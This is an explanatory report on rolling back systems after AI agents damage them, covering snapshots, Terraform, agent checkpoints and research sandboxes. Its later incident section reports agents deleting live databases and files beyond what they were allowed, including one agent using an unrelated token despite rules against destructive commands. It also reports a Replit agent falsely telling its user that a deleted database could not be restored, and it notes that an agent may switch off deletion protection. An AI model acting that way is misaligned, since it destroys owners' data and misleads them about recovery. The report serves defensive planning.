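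A rollback that restores /etc can undo a security measure, because Linux normally keeps its encrypted passwords there. If the shop's owner upgrades the server on Monday, changes a stolen password on Tuesday and rolls back on Wednesday, the stolen password will work again.

The bootc project and Red Hat both warn that a machine with automatic updates on may undo a rollback by installing the faulty version again. The owner should pause automatic updates until a corrected version is available.

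### When the data is newer than the program

Leaving the database alone protects recent orders, but the restored software may be unable to read it. Suppose the agent upgraded the shop from version 17 to version 18 of PostgreSQL, a common database program, and converted the shop's data to the new format. If the owner then rolls back the system, version 17 returns but the data in /var stays in version 18's format, and PostgreSQL can't open data from a different major version.

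The owner could return to version 18 and look for the fault there, or restore a backup from before the conversion. Restoring the backup would lose every order placed since it was made, unless someone first exports them from the new database. The NixOS Wiki's *Downgrade issues* lists programs with this problem, including the password manager 1Password, which will not open if a newer version wrote its data. The page recommends a backup before any upgrade the user may want to reverse.

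Developers can make this less likely by changing the data in stages. If a new version of the shop needs separate columns for first names and surnames, they can add these and keep the old full-name column up to date for a few weeks so that the old program still works. They remove the old column only when they no longer expect to go back to the old program.

Android had the same difficulty with its two slots. *Userdata FS Checkpointing* (Rosenberg and Lawrence, 2018) explained that a phone could return to the old system after a failed update, but Android did not support running the old system with data that the new one had already changed. Android 10 added a checkpoint for user data. According to the Android Open Source Project, one version copies old blocks to free space before they change, much as LVM does. If the update fails, the phone restores the data together with the old system.

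The checkpoint ends before the phone stores new pictures, videos or text messages, since rolling back after that would lose data the owner wants. Android also waits until the checkpoint ends to delete old encryption keys, because the restored data could be unreadable without them.

Android can also roll back a single app. Its rollback service reinstalls the app's previous version and restores the app's data to its state at the time of the update, according to *Rollback Manager*, e Foundation's copy of the service's documentation. The old version can then read its data, but the owner loses whatever the app has saved since the update.

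### How Terraform rebuilds servers, and why the data is missing

Many companies rent their servers, networks and databases from a cloud provider such as Amazon. Infrastructure code is a set of text files that describe what the company wants to rent and how to configure it. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one of the best-known tools for this. It uses these files, called the configuration, and a record of what it has already created, called the state. The state links each item in the configuration to a real one, for example "the orders database" to a server with a particular ID at Amazon.

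A change takes place in two steps:

1. *Plan.* Terraform asks the provider about every item in its state and compares the answers with the configuration. It then lists what it would create, change, replace or delete.
2. *Apply.* If someone approves the plan, Terraform sends the requests to the provider and updates its state as each one succeeds.

If the third of five changes in a Terraform plan fails, Terraform leaves the first two in place. The usual way to go back is to retrieve the older configuration files and apply them. Terraform then makes whatever changes are needed to match those files, which works well for settings. For example, if an agent opened a port in the shop's firewall and the configuration declares the firewall's rules, applying the old configuration closes the port.

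Restoring the configuration does not, however, restore the data in a database. Suppose the configuration describes a PostgreSQL server named "orders" with 100 GB of storage, and the server holds 12,000 orders. An agent removes this description from the files and applies the change, so Terraform deletes the server. When the owner puts the description back and applies it again, Terraform creates a server with the same name and storage but no orders, because neither the configuration nor the state ever contained the database's rows. Terraform finds no further changes to make, since the new server matches the description.

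An agent can cause such a deletion without asking for one. Providers don't allow some settings to be changed on an existing server or database, so Terraform makes the change by deleting it and creating another. Turning on encryption for an existing database on Amazon's database service has this effect. Terraform's plan lists the replacement, but someone approving forty routine changes could miss it.

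| What the agent did | What the next plan shows | What applying it does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a declared firewall rule by hand | The rule differs | Restores the rule |
| Deleted a declared database server by hand | The server is missing | Creates an empty server |
| Rented an extra server outside Terraform | Nothing | Leaves it running |
| Deleted Terraform's state | No record of any server | Tries to create everything a second time |

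A server that Terraform doesn't track matters most after an attack. An intruder or a hijacked agent could leave one running that nobody at the company has listed, and reapplying the configuration wouldn't remove it. To find it, the owner would have to compare Terraform's list with the provider's list or bill.

Restoring Terraform's state from a backup repairs only its record of the servers. It doesn't bring back lost servers, but it does stop Terraform from treating the surviving ones as new. The state can contain passwords, so its backups need protection too.

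### Protecting the data in a cloud database

Infrastructure code can't recreate the orders, so they need separate protection. Agents have already deleted live cloud databases, and providers offer several safeguards against such losses.

Deletion protection is a setting on the database server itself. While it is on, the provider refuses every request to delete the server, regardless of who sends it or which tool they use. But anyone with permission to change the server's settings can normally turn it off. An agent may treat the refusal as another error to fix, switch off the protection and try again. The protection is much stronger if the agent's account can't change that setting.

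Terraform has its own version, called prevent_destroy, which makes it reject any plan that would delete an item. The setting is part of the item's description in the configuration. If the agent removes the whole description, as in the example above, it also removes prevent_destroy, but the provider's setting would still block the deletion.

Neither kind of protection stops an agent that is connected to the database from deleting every order, because deleting rows doesn't delete the server. Point-in-time recovery can undo the deletion. The provider makes regular full backups and keeps the database's log of changes. To restore the database, it loads the last full backup before the chosen moment and then repeats the logged changes up to that moment.

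For example, suppose the provider makes a backup at 3 a.m. and the agent deletes all orders at 2.10 p.m. The owner chooses to restore to 2.09 p.m., so the provider loads the backup and reapplies the changes made between 3 a.m. and 2.09 p.m. Amazon's service puts the result on a new server and leaves the damaged one running, so the owner can copy across any orders that customers placed after 2.10 p.m. The shop's program then has to connect to the new server, which has a different address.

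On Amazon's service, deleting a server can also delete its automatic backups. Whoever deletes the server can choose to keep the backups or take a final snapshot, but doesn't have to do either. A company that relies on these backups should check what its Terraform configuration specifies, or keep another copy under an account that the agent cannot use.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The provider makes the item unusable immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Amazon's service for encryption keys requires a wait of 7 to 30 days, because nobody could read the encrypted data without the key. The owner can cancel the deletion during that time. Some services also offer immediate deletion, which an agent's account shouldn't have permission to use.

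### Downgrade attacks

Rolling back software can reopen a security flaw, as it might with the laptop's driver. In a downgrade attack, an attacker deliberately causes such a rollback and doesn't need to write malicious software. The old version is genuine and carries the developer's valid signature, so a check of the signature alone will accept it.

One defence is a minimum version number. The developer gives each system image a number and raises it when a release fixes a serious flaw. The device stores the minimum in protected hardware and will not start any image with a lower number. Android phones and ChromeOS devices have this protection.

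Enforcing a minimum version number conflicts with the automatic return to an old slot. Suppose slot A holds version 7 and slot B holds the update, version 8. If the device raised its minimum to 8 as soon as the update arrived, and slot B then failed to start, the device couldn't start slot A either. It should therefore raise the minimum only after the new version has started successfully. From then on, the owner can't return to version 7, even to avoid a bug in version 8 that has nothing to do with security.

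Package managers face a related attack through their download servers. An attacker who controls a server can offer an old list of packages, with its genuine signature, so that machines install old versions or miss new ones. The Update Framework, a widely used design for distributing software safely, defends against both. The developer signs files that list the current releases, and each file has a version number and an expiry date. A machine rejects a list with a lower number than the last one it accepted. It also rejects an expired list, so an attacker who keeps serving an old one can delay updates only until that date. The shortest-lived list may be valid for only about a day.

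A filesystem rollback can weaken this defence because the machine usually stores the last number it accepted in an ordinary file. Say the machine has accepted list 12, and the owner restores a snapshot from when it had accepted list 10. An attacker could now offer list 11, which the machine would have refused before the rollback. The expiry date still protects the machine if list 11 has expired and the machine's clock is right. Storing the number in protected hardware avoids the problem because restoring a disk doesn't change it.

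Expiry dates and version numbers on a list also don't stop an administrator, or an agent with administrator rights, from deliberately installing an old package. An agent might do this because it followed forum advice for fixing an error, or instructions on a hostile web page. The developer's signature would be valid in both cases. The owner can reduce this risk by requiring approval for any installation that lowers a version number, which most package managers can report before they make the change.

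## How do agent products save and restore an agent's work?

Snapshots and system images preserve a machine's state regardless of who changed it or why. Many agent products also make their own checkpoints, timed to fit the agent's work. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's record of its progress. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cline and Hermes save a project's files. Sandbox providers such as E2B save a whole machine, including its running programs.

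Suppose the teapot shop keeps its products in products.csv, which has 500 rows. The owner asks an agent to remove the duplicates, and it deletes 100 rows that were not duplicates. Whether the owner can recover those rows depends on which of these checkpoints the agent product made.

### Saving the agent's progress

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, is a framework, a software library that developers use to build a harness. The developer describes the agent as a set of steps, such as asking the model what to do and then running a command. A LangGraph checkpoint contains the data that the steps pass to one another, including the conversation and any results so far. According to LangChain, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every super-step, a round in which one or more steps run, sometimes in parallel. An agent with two steps that run one after the other produces four checkpoints: an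 empty one, one with the user's request, and one after each step.

If the harness crashes, LangGraph can resume from a checkpoint without repeating the steps before it. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, going back to an earlier checkpoint reruns all later steps, including model calls and requests to online services, and repeating those requests can itself do harm.

The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes checkpoints to storage. In "exit" mode it writes them only when the run ends, so a crash before then loses the whole run. The other two modes write during the run. In the JavaScript version, though, even the stricter of them lets the next step start before the write has finished, so a crash can still lose the latest checkpoints.

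CrewAI is a framework for teams of agents. According to CrewAI, it saves a checkpoint by default each time an agent finishes a task, and a restore rebuilds the team from the saved file and skips the finished tasks. Developers can attach guardrails, which check a task's output before the team uses it. CrewAI saves guardrails written as plain text but not those written as code, so a restored team may run without a check that the original team had.

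Neither framework's checkpoint contains products.csv unless the developer puts a copy into the saved data. Without that copy, restoring a checkpoint would leave the file with 400 rows.

### Saving the project's files

Coding agents usually work in one project folder, and many save it with Git, a program that stores successive versions of files in a repository. Saving an agent's checkpoints in the project's own repository would fill the project's history with unfinished versions, so these agents usually save them in a separate "shadow" repository. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes this design, and Docker's *Snapshots* describes the same one for another agent.

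Cline saves a checkpoint after every file edit and every command. The user can restore the files to a checkpoint, delete the messages that came after it, or do both. For products.csv, restoring only the files would be best, because the agent would still have the conversation in which it made the mistake and the owner could explain what went wrong.

Because Cline saves only after each step, no checkpoint contains a row that the owner adds by hand and the agent's next command deletes.

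According to Anthropic, Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps copies of only the files that its editing tools change, not the whole folder. It keeps these copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. Like Cline, it can restore the files, the conversation or both.

Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, saves checkpoints to a shadow repository before the agent acts. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the triggers are the agent's two file-writing tools and a set of destructive commands, including those that delete, move or overwrite files. The feature is off by default, partly because most users never roll back. Hermes makes at most one checkpoint per folder per conversation turn. If the agent edits products.csv ten times for one request, the owner can return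 only to the version from before the first edit.

Hermes also saves the current files before a rollback, so the owner can reverse it. To protect the owner's hand edits, Hermes records what its file-writing tools last wrote to each file, and a normal rollback skips any file whose contents no longer match that record. But it would also skip files the agent changed with a shell command, leaving any damage in place. The owner can restore those files with the --all option, which also overwrites hand edits.

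### What these file checkpoints miss

The largest gap in Claude Code's checkpoints is that they don't track changes made by shell commands. They track only changes made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build on the same software. The owner could therefore restore the 100 rows if the agent removed them with the Edit tool, but not if it removed them by running a script. Claude Code also usually fails to restore edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, and it skips files that are links to other files.

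Cline would save the project after either kind of change. Hermes would create a checkpoint for the commands on its list, but running an existing script that deletes rows wouldn't trigger one by itself, because the script isn't on the list.

Checkpoints can also miss files outside the project folder. According to AWS, Amazon's Kiro agent doesn't track files outside the folder it works in, and it deletes its shadow repository when the session ends. Hermes doesn't save a user's whole home folder because it is too broad, so an agent tidying a laptop from that folder could delete photos without a checkpoint to restore them. Hermes also makes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files.

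Large files and long histories are a problem because a shadow repository stores the data a second time. Hermes therefore has several limits, all of which the user can see in its documentation and some of which the user can change:

| What Hermes limits | Default | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one file | 10 MB | Hermes leaves the file out of the checkpoint |
| Files in one folder | 50,000 | Hermes doesn't save the folder |
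| Checkpoints per project | 20 | Hermes drops the oldest |
| Size of all checkpoints together | 500 MB | Hermes drops the oldest from each project in turn, but keeps at least one per project |
| Time since the project's last use | 7 days | Hermes deletes the project's checkpoints |

All projects share the 500 MB, so heavy work on one project can push out the older checkpoints of another. If a save fails, Hermes continues with the agent's action anyway. CrewAI does the same with its automatic checkpoints, so with either product it is worth confirming that a checkpoint exists before starting anything risky.

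Many products also leave out certain kinds of file. IBM says its Bob agent excludes installed libraries, media, archives, databases and logs by default. Leaving out libraries makes sense because the user can download them again, but the shop's orders can't be replaced that way. In a July 2026 forum post, *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a user of the Cursor code editor described how code that the agent had written and run deleted a data folder inside the project. The folder held chat logs and characters that users had created. Git was set to ignore the folder, and every attempt at recovery failed.

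If a project contains another Git repository, Hermes saves only a reference to the inner repository, not its files. It labels these checkpoints and blocks restoring the whole folder from them. This is inconvenient, but safer than reporting a successful restore when files are missing.

Replit is an online service for building and running apps. Its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that Replit's agent saves a checkpoint at milestones, such as after finishing a feature or before trying to fix a serious problem. Each checkpoint contains the project's files, installed packages, the conversation and the contents of the connected database. A rollback restores the database only if the user selects that option, and even then it restores only the development database, which the developer uses for testing. The production database, which customers use, needs a separate point-in-time restore.

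### Saving a whole sandbox

A sandbox is an environment, often a virtual machine, where an agent can work without access to the rest of the computer. E2B rents out sandboxes for agents and can save a sandbox's files and memory, including running programs and the data they have loaded. According to E2B, pausing a sandbox takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte of memory, and resuming it takes about 1 second.

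E2B also offers snapshots, which interrupt the sandbox only briefly. To roll back, the user starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. The damaged sandbox keeps running, so the user can examine it but has to stop it separately. The user can start many sandboxes from one snapshot, which lets several agents try different approaches from the same point.

Pausing an E2B sandbox or taking a snapshot of it disconnects any programs connected to it. E2B deletes a sandbox by default when its time limit runs out, so a user who leaves one unattended needs to check that it is set to pause instead. E2B also has a lighter option that saves only the files. With this option, the sandbox restarts when the user resumes it, and everything in memory is lost, according to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*.

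| Product | What it saves | When it saves | An example of what a restore misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Data passed between steps | After each super-step | Files the agent changed |
| CrewAI | The team's settings, memory and task results | After each finished task | Guardrails written as code |
| Claude Code | Files its editing tools change | Before each user prompt | Changes by shell commands |
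| Cline | Project files | After each edit or command | Files outside the project |
| Hermes | Project files, within limits | Before edits and listed commands | Files over 10 MB |
| Replit | Project, conversation and database | At milestones | The production database |
| E2B | A sandbox's files and memory | On request | Anything outside the sandbox |

### Why files and memory have to match

Saving only the files is enough if no program is using them, but agents often leave programs running between steps, and those programs hold copies of the data in memory.

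Say a program has loaded all 500 rows of products.csv when the harness makes a checkpoint. The agent then deletes 100 rows from the file, and the program reloads it. If the owner restores only the file, the program still has 400 rows in memory, and the next time it saves them, it overwrites the restored file and the 100 rows are lost again. If the owner restores only the program, it has all 500 rows in memory, but the file still has 400. The program doesn't save its rows because they were already in the file at the checkpoint.

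One way to avoid this is to restore the files and restart every program, repeating the agent's earlier actions to rebuild what was in memory. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that this approach took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore on coding tasks. Their system, also called DeltaBox, restores files and memory together in about 2 milliseconds.

### How DeltaBox makes a checkpoint

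DeltaBox is fast because it doesn't copy data that hasn't changed. In the tasks Dong and colleagues studied, an average step changed about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files.

For the files, DeltaBox uses an overlay filesystem, in which changes go into a writable layer above read-only ones. For the memory, it uses an operation called fork, which makes a second copy of a running program. The two copies share unchanged memory by copy-on-write, much as a snapshot shares blocks with the live files. A checkpoint works like this:

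1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply, so no file is half-written.
2. DeltaBox forks the agent's program and freezes the copy. The original continues.
3. It makes the current writable layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top.
4. It records the frozen program and the set of layers as one checkpoint. If something fails before this step, there is no half-finished checkpoint to restore by mistake.

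To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches the filesystem to the recorded layers with a new empty layer on top, and forks the frozen copy of the program. The forked program gets no commands until both it and the filesystem are ready. It then continues from just after the checkpoint, and the frozen copy remains available for another rollback.

The layers of an ordinary Linux overlay filesystem are fixed once the system attaches it, and the system can't detach it while the agent has files open. Dong and colleagues modified the overlay so that its layers can change during use. Their version also copies only the 4 KB blocks that a program changes, instead of the whole file.

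Frozen programs take up memory. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints in one test. DeltaBox also writes each program's memory to disk in the background, using a Linux tool called CRIU, so it can discard frozen copies when memory runs short. Restoring from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds. DeltaBox uses this slower method too if the agent still has other programs running at the checkpoint, because fork doesn't copy them all safely.

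### How much faster it is

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent used tree search, trying several possible next steps, scoring the results, and often going back to an earlier point to try another path. Each run had 30 rounds and averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores.

| System | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
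|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, another sandbox system | 840 ms | 644 ms |

These E2B checkpoints saved only changes since the previous checkpoint, so they were much quicker than the full pause described in E2B's documentation. At these averages, checkpoints and restores would take about 40 seconds per run with E2B (26.4 × 1.072 + 27.8 × 0.425). With DeltaBox, the restores would add about 0.05 seconds, and the checkpoints would add no delay because they happen while the model is preparing its reply. When the researchers replayed 12 complete runs, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

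DeltaBox is faster partly because it restores less. E2B restores an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox restores programs and one project folder inside a machine that keeps running. An E2B snapshot can therefore recover a file that the agent damaged elsewhere in the sandbox, which a DeltaBox rollback can't do. The speed matters mainly for searches that roll back dozens of times. An owner who wants to recover products.csv once wouldn't notice the difference between 2 and 425 milliseconds, and would be better off with E2B because it restores more.

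### Two other designs

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, designed BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch, a view of the folder that keeps its changes separate. If three agents look for duplicates in products.csv in three different ways, the first to pass the owner's test can commit its changes to the real folder, and BranchFS invalidates the other two branches. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder had 100 files or 10,000, and committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS needs no administrator rights, but it covers only files. Wang and Zheng also proposed, but had not yet built, an addition to Linux that would manage each branch's programs and memory.

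Planarian, from Guo and colleagues, covers more than DeltaBox or BranchFS. It combines a ZFS snapshot of the sandbox's files with a CRIU copy of its running programs. It also records how to reverse the agent's changes to a remote database, and blocks changes it can't reverse. After a rollback, Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note about what happened, so the agent can avoid the same mistake. Guo and colleagues found that Planarian added 1–3% to the time agents needed for system administration and database tasks, even with a checkpoint after every action.

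Rollback also helped an agent play a Mario game. Given 100 steps, an agent that could return to earlier states of the game scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. Taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised the score, so rollback accounts for only part of that gain. Guo and colleagues included this comparison because pausing for a snapshot can change the game's timing.

### Rolling back when a command fails

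In all these systems, someone or something has to decide when to roll back. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, makes the decision automatic by treating each command as a transaction. The system sorts commands into three groups. It runs harmless ones, such as listing files, without a checkpoint. It blocks those it recognises as dangerous, such as erasing the whole disk. For everything else, it works like this:

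1. It copies the project folder.
2. It runs the command.
3. It checks the exit code, a number with which a command reports its result. Zero means success.
4. If the code isn't zero, it restores the copy. If it is zero, it deletes the copy.

This works well for an installation that stops halfway and leaves the folder in a mess. It doesn't help with products.csv, because an exit code shows whether a command ran properly, not whether the owner wanted it. The command that deletes the 100 rows does what the agent asked, so it reports success, and the system deletes the only copy that still has those rows.

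Yan reports a 100% success rate, but the test was small. It had ten scenarios and 20 attempts in each of four categories: harmless commands, blocked commands, failed commands and valid changes. None of these categories covers commands that run successfully but do the wrong thing. Even for failed commands, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%, assuming the attempts were independent.

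The 14.5% overhead that Yan gives is also wrong. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 1.82 seconds, or about 39%.

Copying the 250 MB project folder took most of the extra time. Yan's test machine already stored its files on ZFS, where a snapshot would have been almost instant. The snapshot would also have taken up little enough disk space to keep for a few days after each successful command, giving the owner time to notice the missing products.

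## What happened when agents damaged real systems and people tried to restore them?

Yan planned the failures in those tests. In real accidents, agents have deleted live databases and years of work, and sometimes the backups disappeared too. How much people could recover depended on which copies existed and whether the agent's credentials (the passwords and access keys it could use) also gave it access to those copies. The cases below all appear to be accidents, since nobody involved has reported an attacker.

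### PocketOS: the backups were in the deleted volume

An AI agent deleted production data at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. About 30 hours after it happened, while much of the data was still missing, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

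The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also authorised deleting volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

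When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the command itself, because the model wrote it afterwards and may not have described the real cause. The deletion happened even though, according to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

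PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The token therefore gave access to both, and one command deleted the database and every backup in the volume. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but backing up more often would not have helped, because the command would have deleted those copies too. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

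PocketOS restored that backup first, so its customers could use the software again, but with three months of records missing. The next day, a Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up during those three months no longer had accounts in the database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

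On 27 April, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway probably used the "disaster backups" it keeps at another site, even for customers who have not set up any backups themselves, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used. Some of the ordinary backups may also have survived, although the deletion had made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

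Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers and that customers can't limit them. Railway's Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower tokens, including ones that work for only one project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Before the accident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through the dashboard, but it carried out a program's deletion command immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays deleting the backups. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved the data. But 48 hours would be too short if an agent deleted a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody checked until Monday.

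### DataTalks.Club: a Terraform cleanup that deleted the live platform

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an account of the accident under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform. It went wrong in stages:

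1. Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform configuration that already managed the live course platform. This saved perhaps $5–10 a month. Claude had advised keeping the two separate.
2. Terraform's state was still on Grigorev's old laptop. On the new one, Terraform found no record of the existing platform and started creating everything again. Grigorev stopped it, but by then it had created some duplicates.
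3. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state across from the other laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder. Grigorev didn't notice that Terraform's record now listed the live platform.
4. The agent proposed a simpler way to finish the cleanup, the command "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state. Grigorev let it run, and it deleted the live database, the servers and the network.

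In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. He had also told it explicitly not to touch the live platform. The small setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause, only created duplicates by itself. The deletion also required the swapped state and a command that Grigorev could have stopped.

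At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because Amazon made a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. But the agent's credentials also gave it access to the snapshots, and its command had deleted them along with the database. The event log still listed that morning's snapshot, but clicking the entry didn't open it.

Amazon had kept a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. To report a technical fault, he had to upgrade to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the snapshot existed, but Amazon didn't make it available until about 24 hours after the deletion. While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt other parts of the platform fairly quickly from the Terraform configuration, but he could recover the students' work only from the snapshot.

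The restored database contained two and a half years of coursework, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. If Amazon restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, the database would be missing anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. Grigorev doesn't mention any missing submissions and told Rootly that everything was back to normal.

He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has turned on deletion protection and exports the data every night to storage that Terraform doesn't manage. A script also builds a new database from the latest backup each night and runs a simple query on it, so he should learn of an unusable backup within a day. He still keeps both projects in one Amazon account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person.

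### Replit: the agent wrongly said that nobody could restore the data

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent used by Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, deleted a database without permission. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, identifies it as the company's live production database. The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored.

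The agent's answer was false. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said that checkpoints reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation when a user asks about restoring data. The account of the recovery comes from Replit, and IT Brew does not report how long it took. It is also unclear whether the agent could have deleted the checkpoints.

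If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have rebuilt the database by hand when he could have restored it. The owners of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club faced a similar risk, because their providers' control panels showed no usable recent backup even though a copy existed. After a deletion, it makes sense to stop the agent and ask the provider what copies it still has before rebuilding anything.

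Agents can also report damage that never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) wrote on Railway's forum that the company's built-in agent had erased a database and had suggested finding a backup. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them.

### A live database used as a scratch copy

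The next two cases come from developers' posts on Reddit, and nobody has independently confirmed them. Antipov (2026) describes the first in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"). In July 2026, a developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The agent had a direct connection to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and permission to run commands and fix problems.

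The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. One of its commands needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave the command the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from outdated instructions that didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables no longer existed. The damage affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer what it had done.

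The developer recovered much of the content, but not all of it, from backups and data that survived elsewhere, and had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov does not say how long recovery took or whether the agent could have reached the backups.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The second Reddit case appeared in September 2026. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The job included updating a mirror, a second copy of the project for testing.

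Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something") that the existing script couldn't update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

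The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer worked out that 7,332 of the deleted files belonged to the mirror, which leaves 48,218 from the live project. The script had already finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read its message.

The project's Git history was in a folder inside the project, so the script damaged it too. The developer admitted having no current copy in an online repository. SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable, and neither it nor Antipov reports that the developer recovered any files. Claude Code's checkpoints wouldn't have helped, since a script deleted the files. Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without an added Linux environment.

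The developer later deleted the Reddit post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The deletion makes the account harder to check.

### A law professor's notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Instead, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

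Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, a service that synchronises files between computers and keeps earlier versions online. Cross (2026) dates the deletion to 4 November 2026 in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Tom's Hardware reported the recovery on 6 November, so the recovery took at most two days if Cross's date is right.

Cross describes the version history as outside Claude's reach. This is plausible but hard to check, since Cross also notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or how it reached his files. An agent that could use a browser logged in to Dropbox might be able to delete the old versions too.

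### A television season with a disputed cause

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality programme. The story came from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edited episodes.

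The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. Gil reports that it first said the cause was unclear. After an investigation, it blamed "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". No published evidence shows which account is correct, so this case is weak evidence of how often agents delete things.

The edit wasn't recovered because Mastiff's backup hadn't worked, according to TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist. The raw footage survived, but the company has to edit every episode again. The deletion happened five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

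### Did copies outside the agent's reach bring the data back?

PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Baude each had a recent copy that the agent apparently couldn't delete, and all three got their data back. The developer who lost 48,218 files had only a local history, which the agent's script could reach. These cases support keeping a copy under credentials that the agent doesn't have, although three recoveries are too few to show how reliable such copies are.

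A copy that survives also has to be recent and usable. PocketOS's backup survived the deletion but was three months old, so a rental company couldn't use it to find out who was collecting a car that Saturday. Mastiff's backup failed when the company needed it. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also depended on copies that only their providers could restore. Neither owner had arranged for those copies or knew about them at first.

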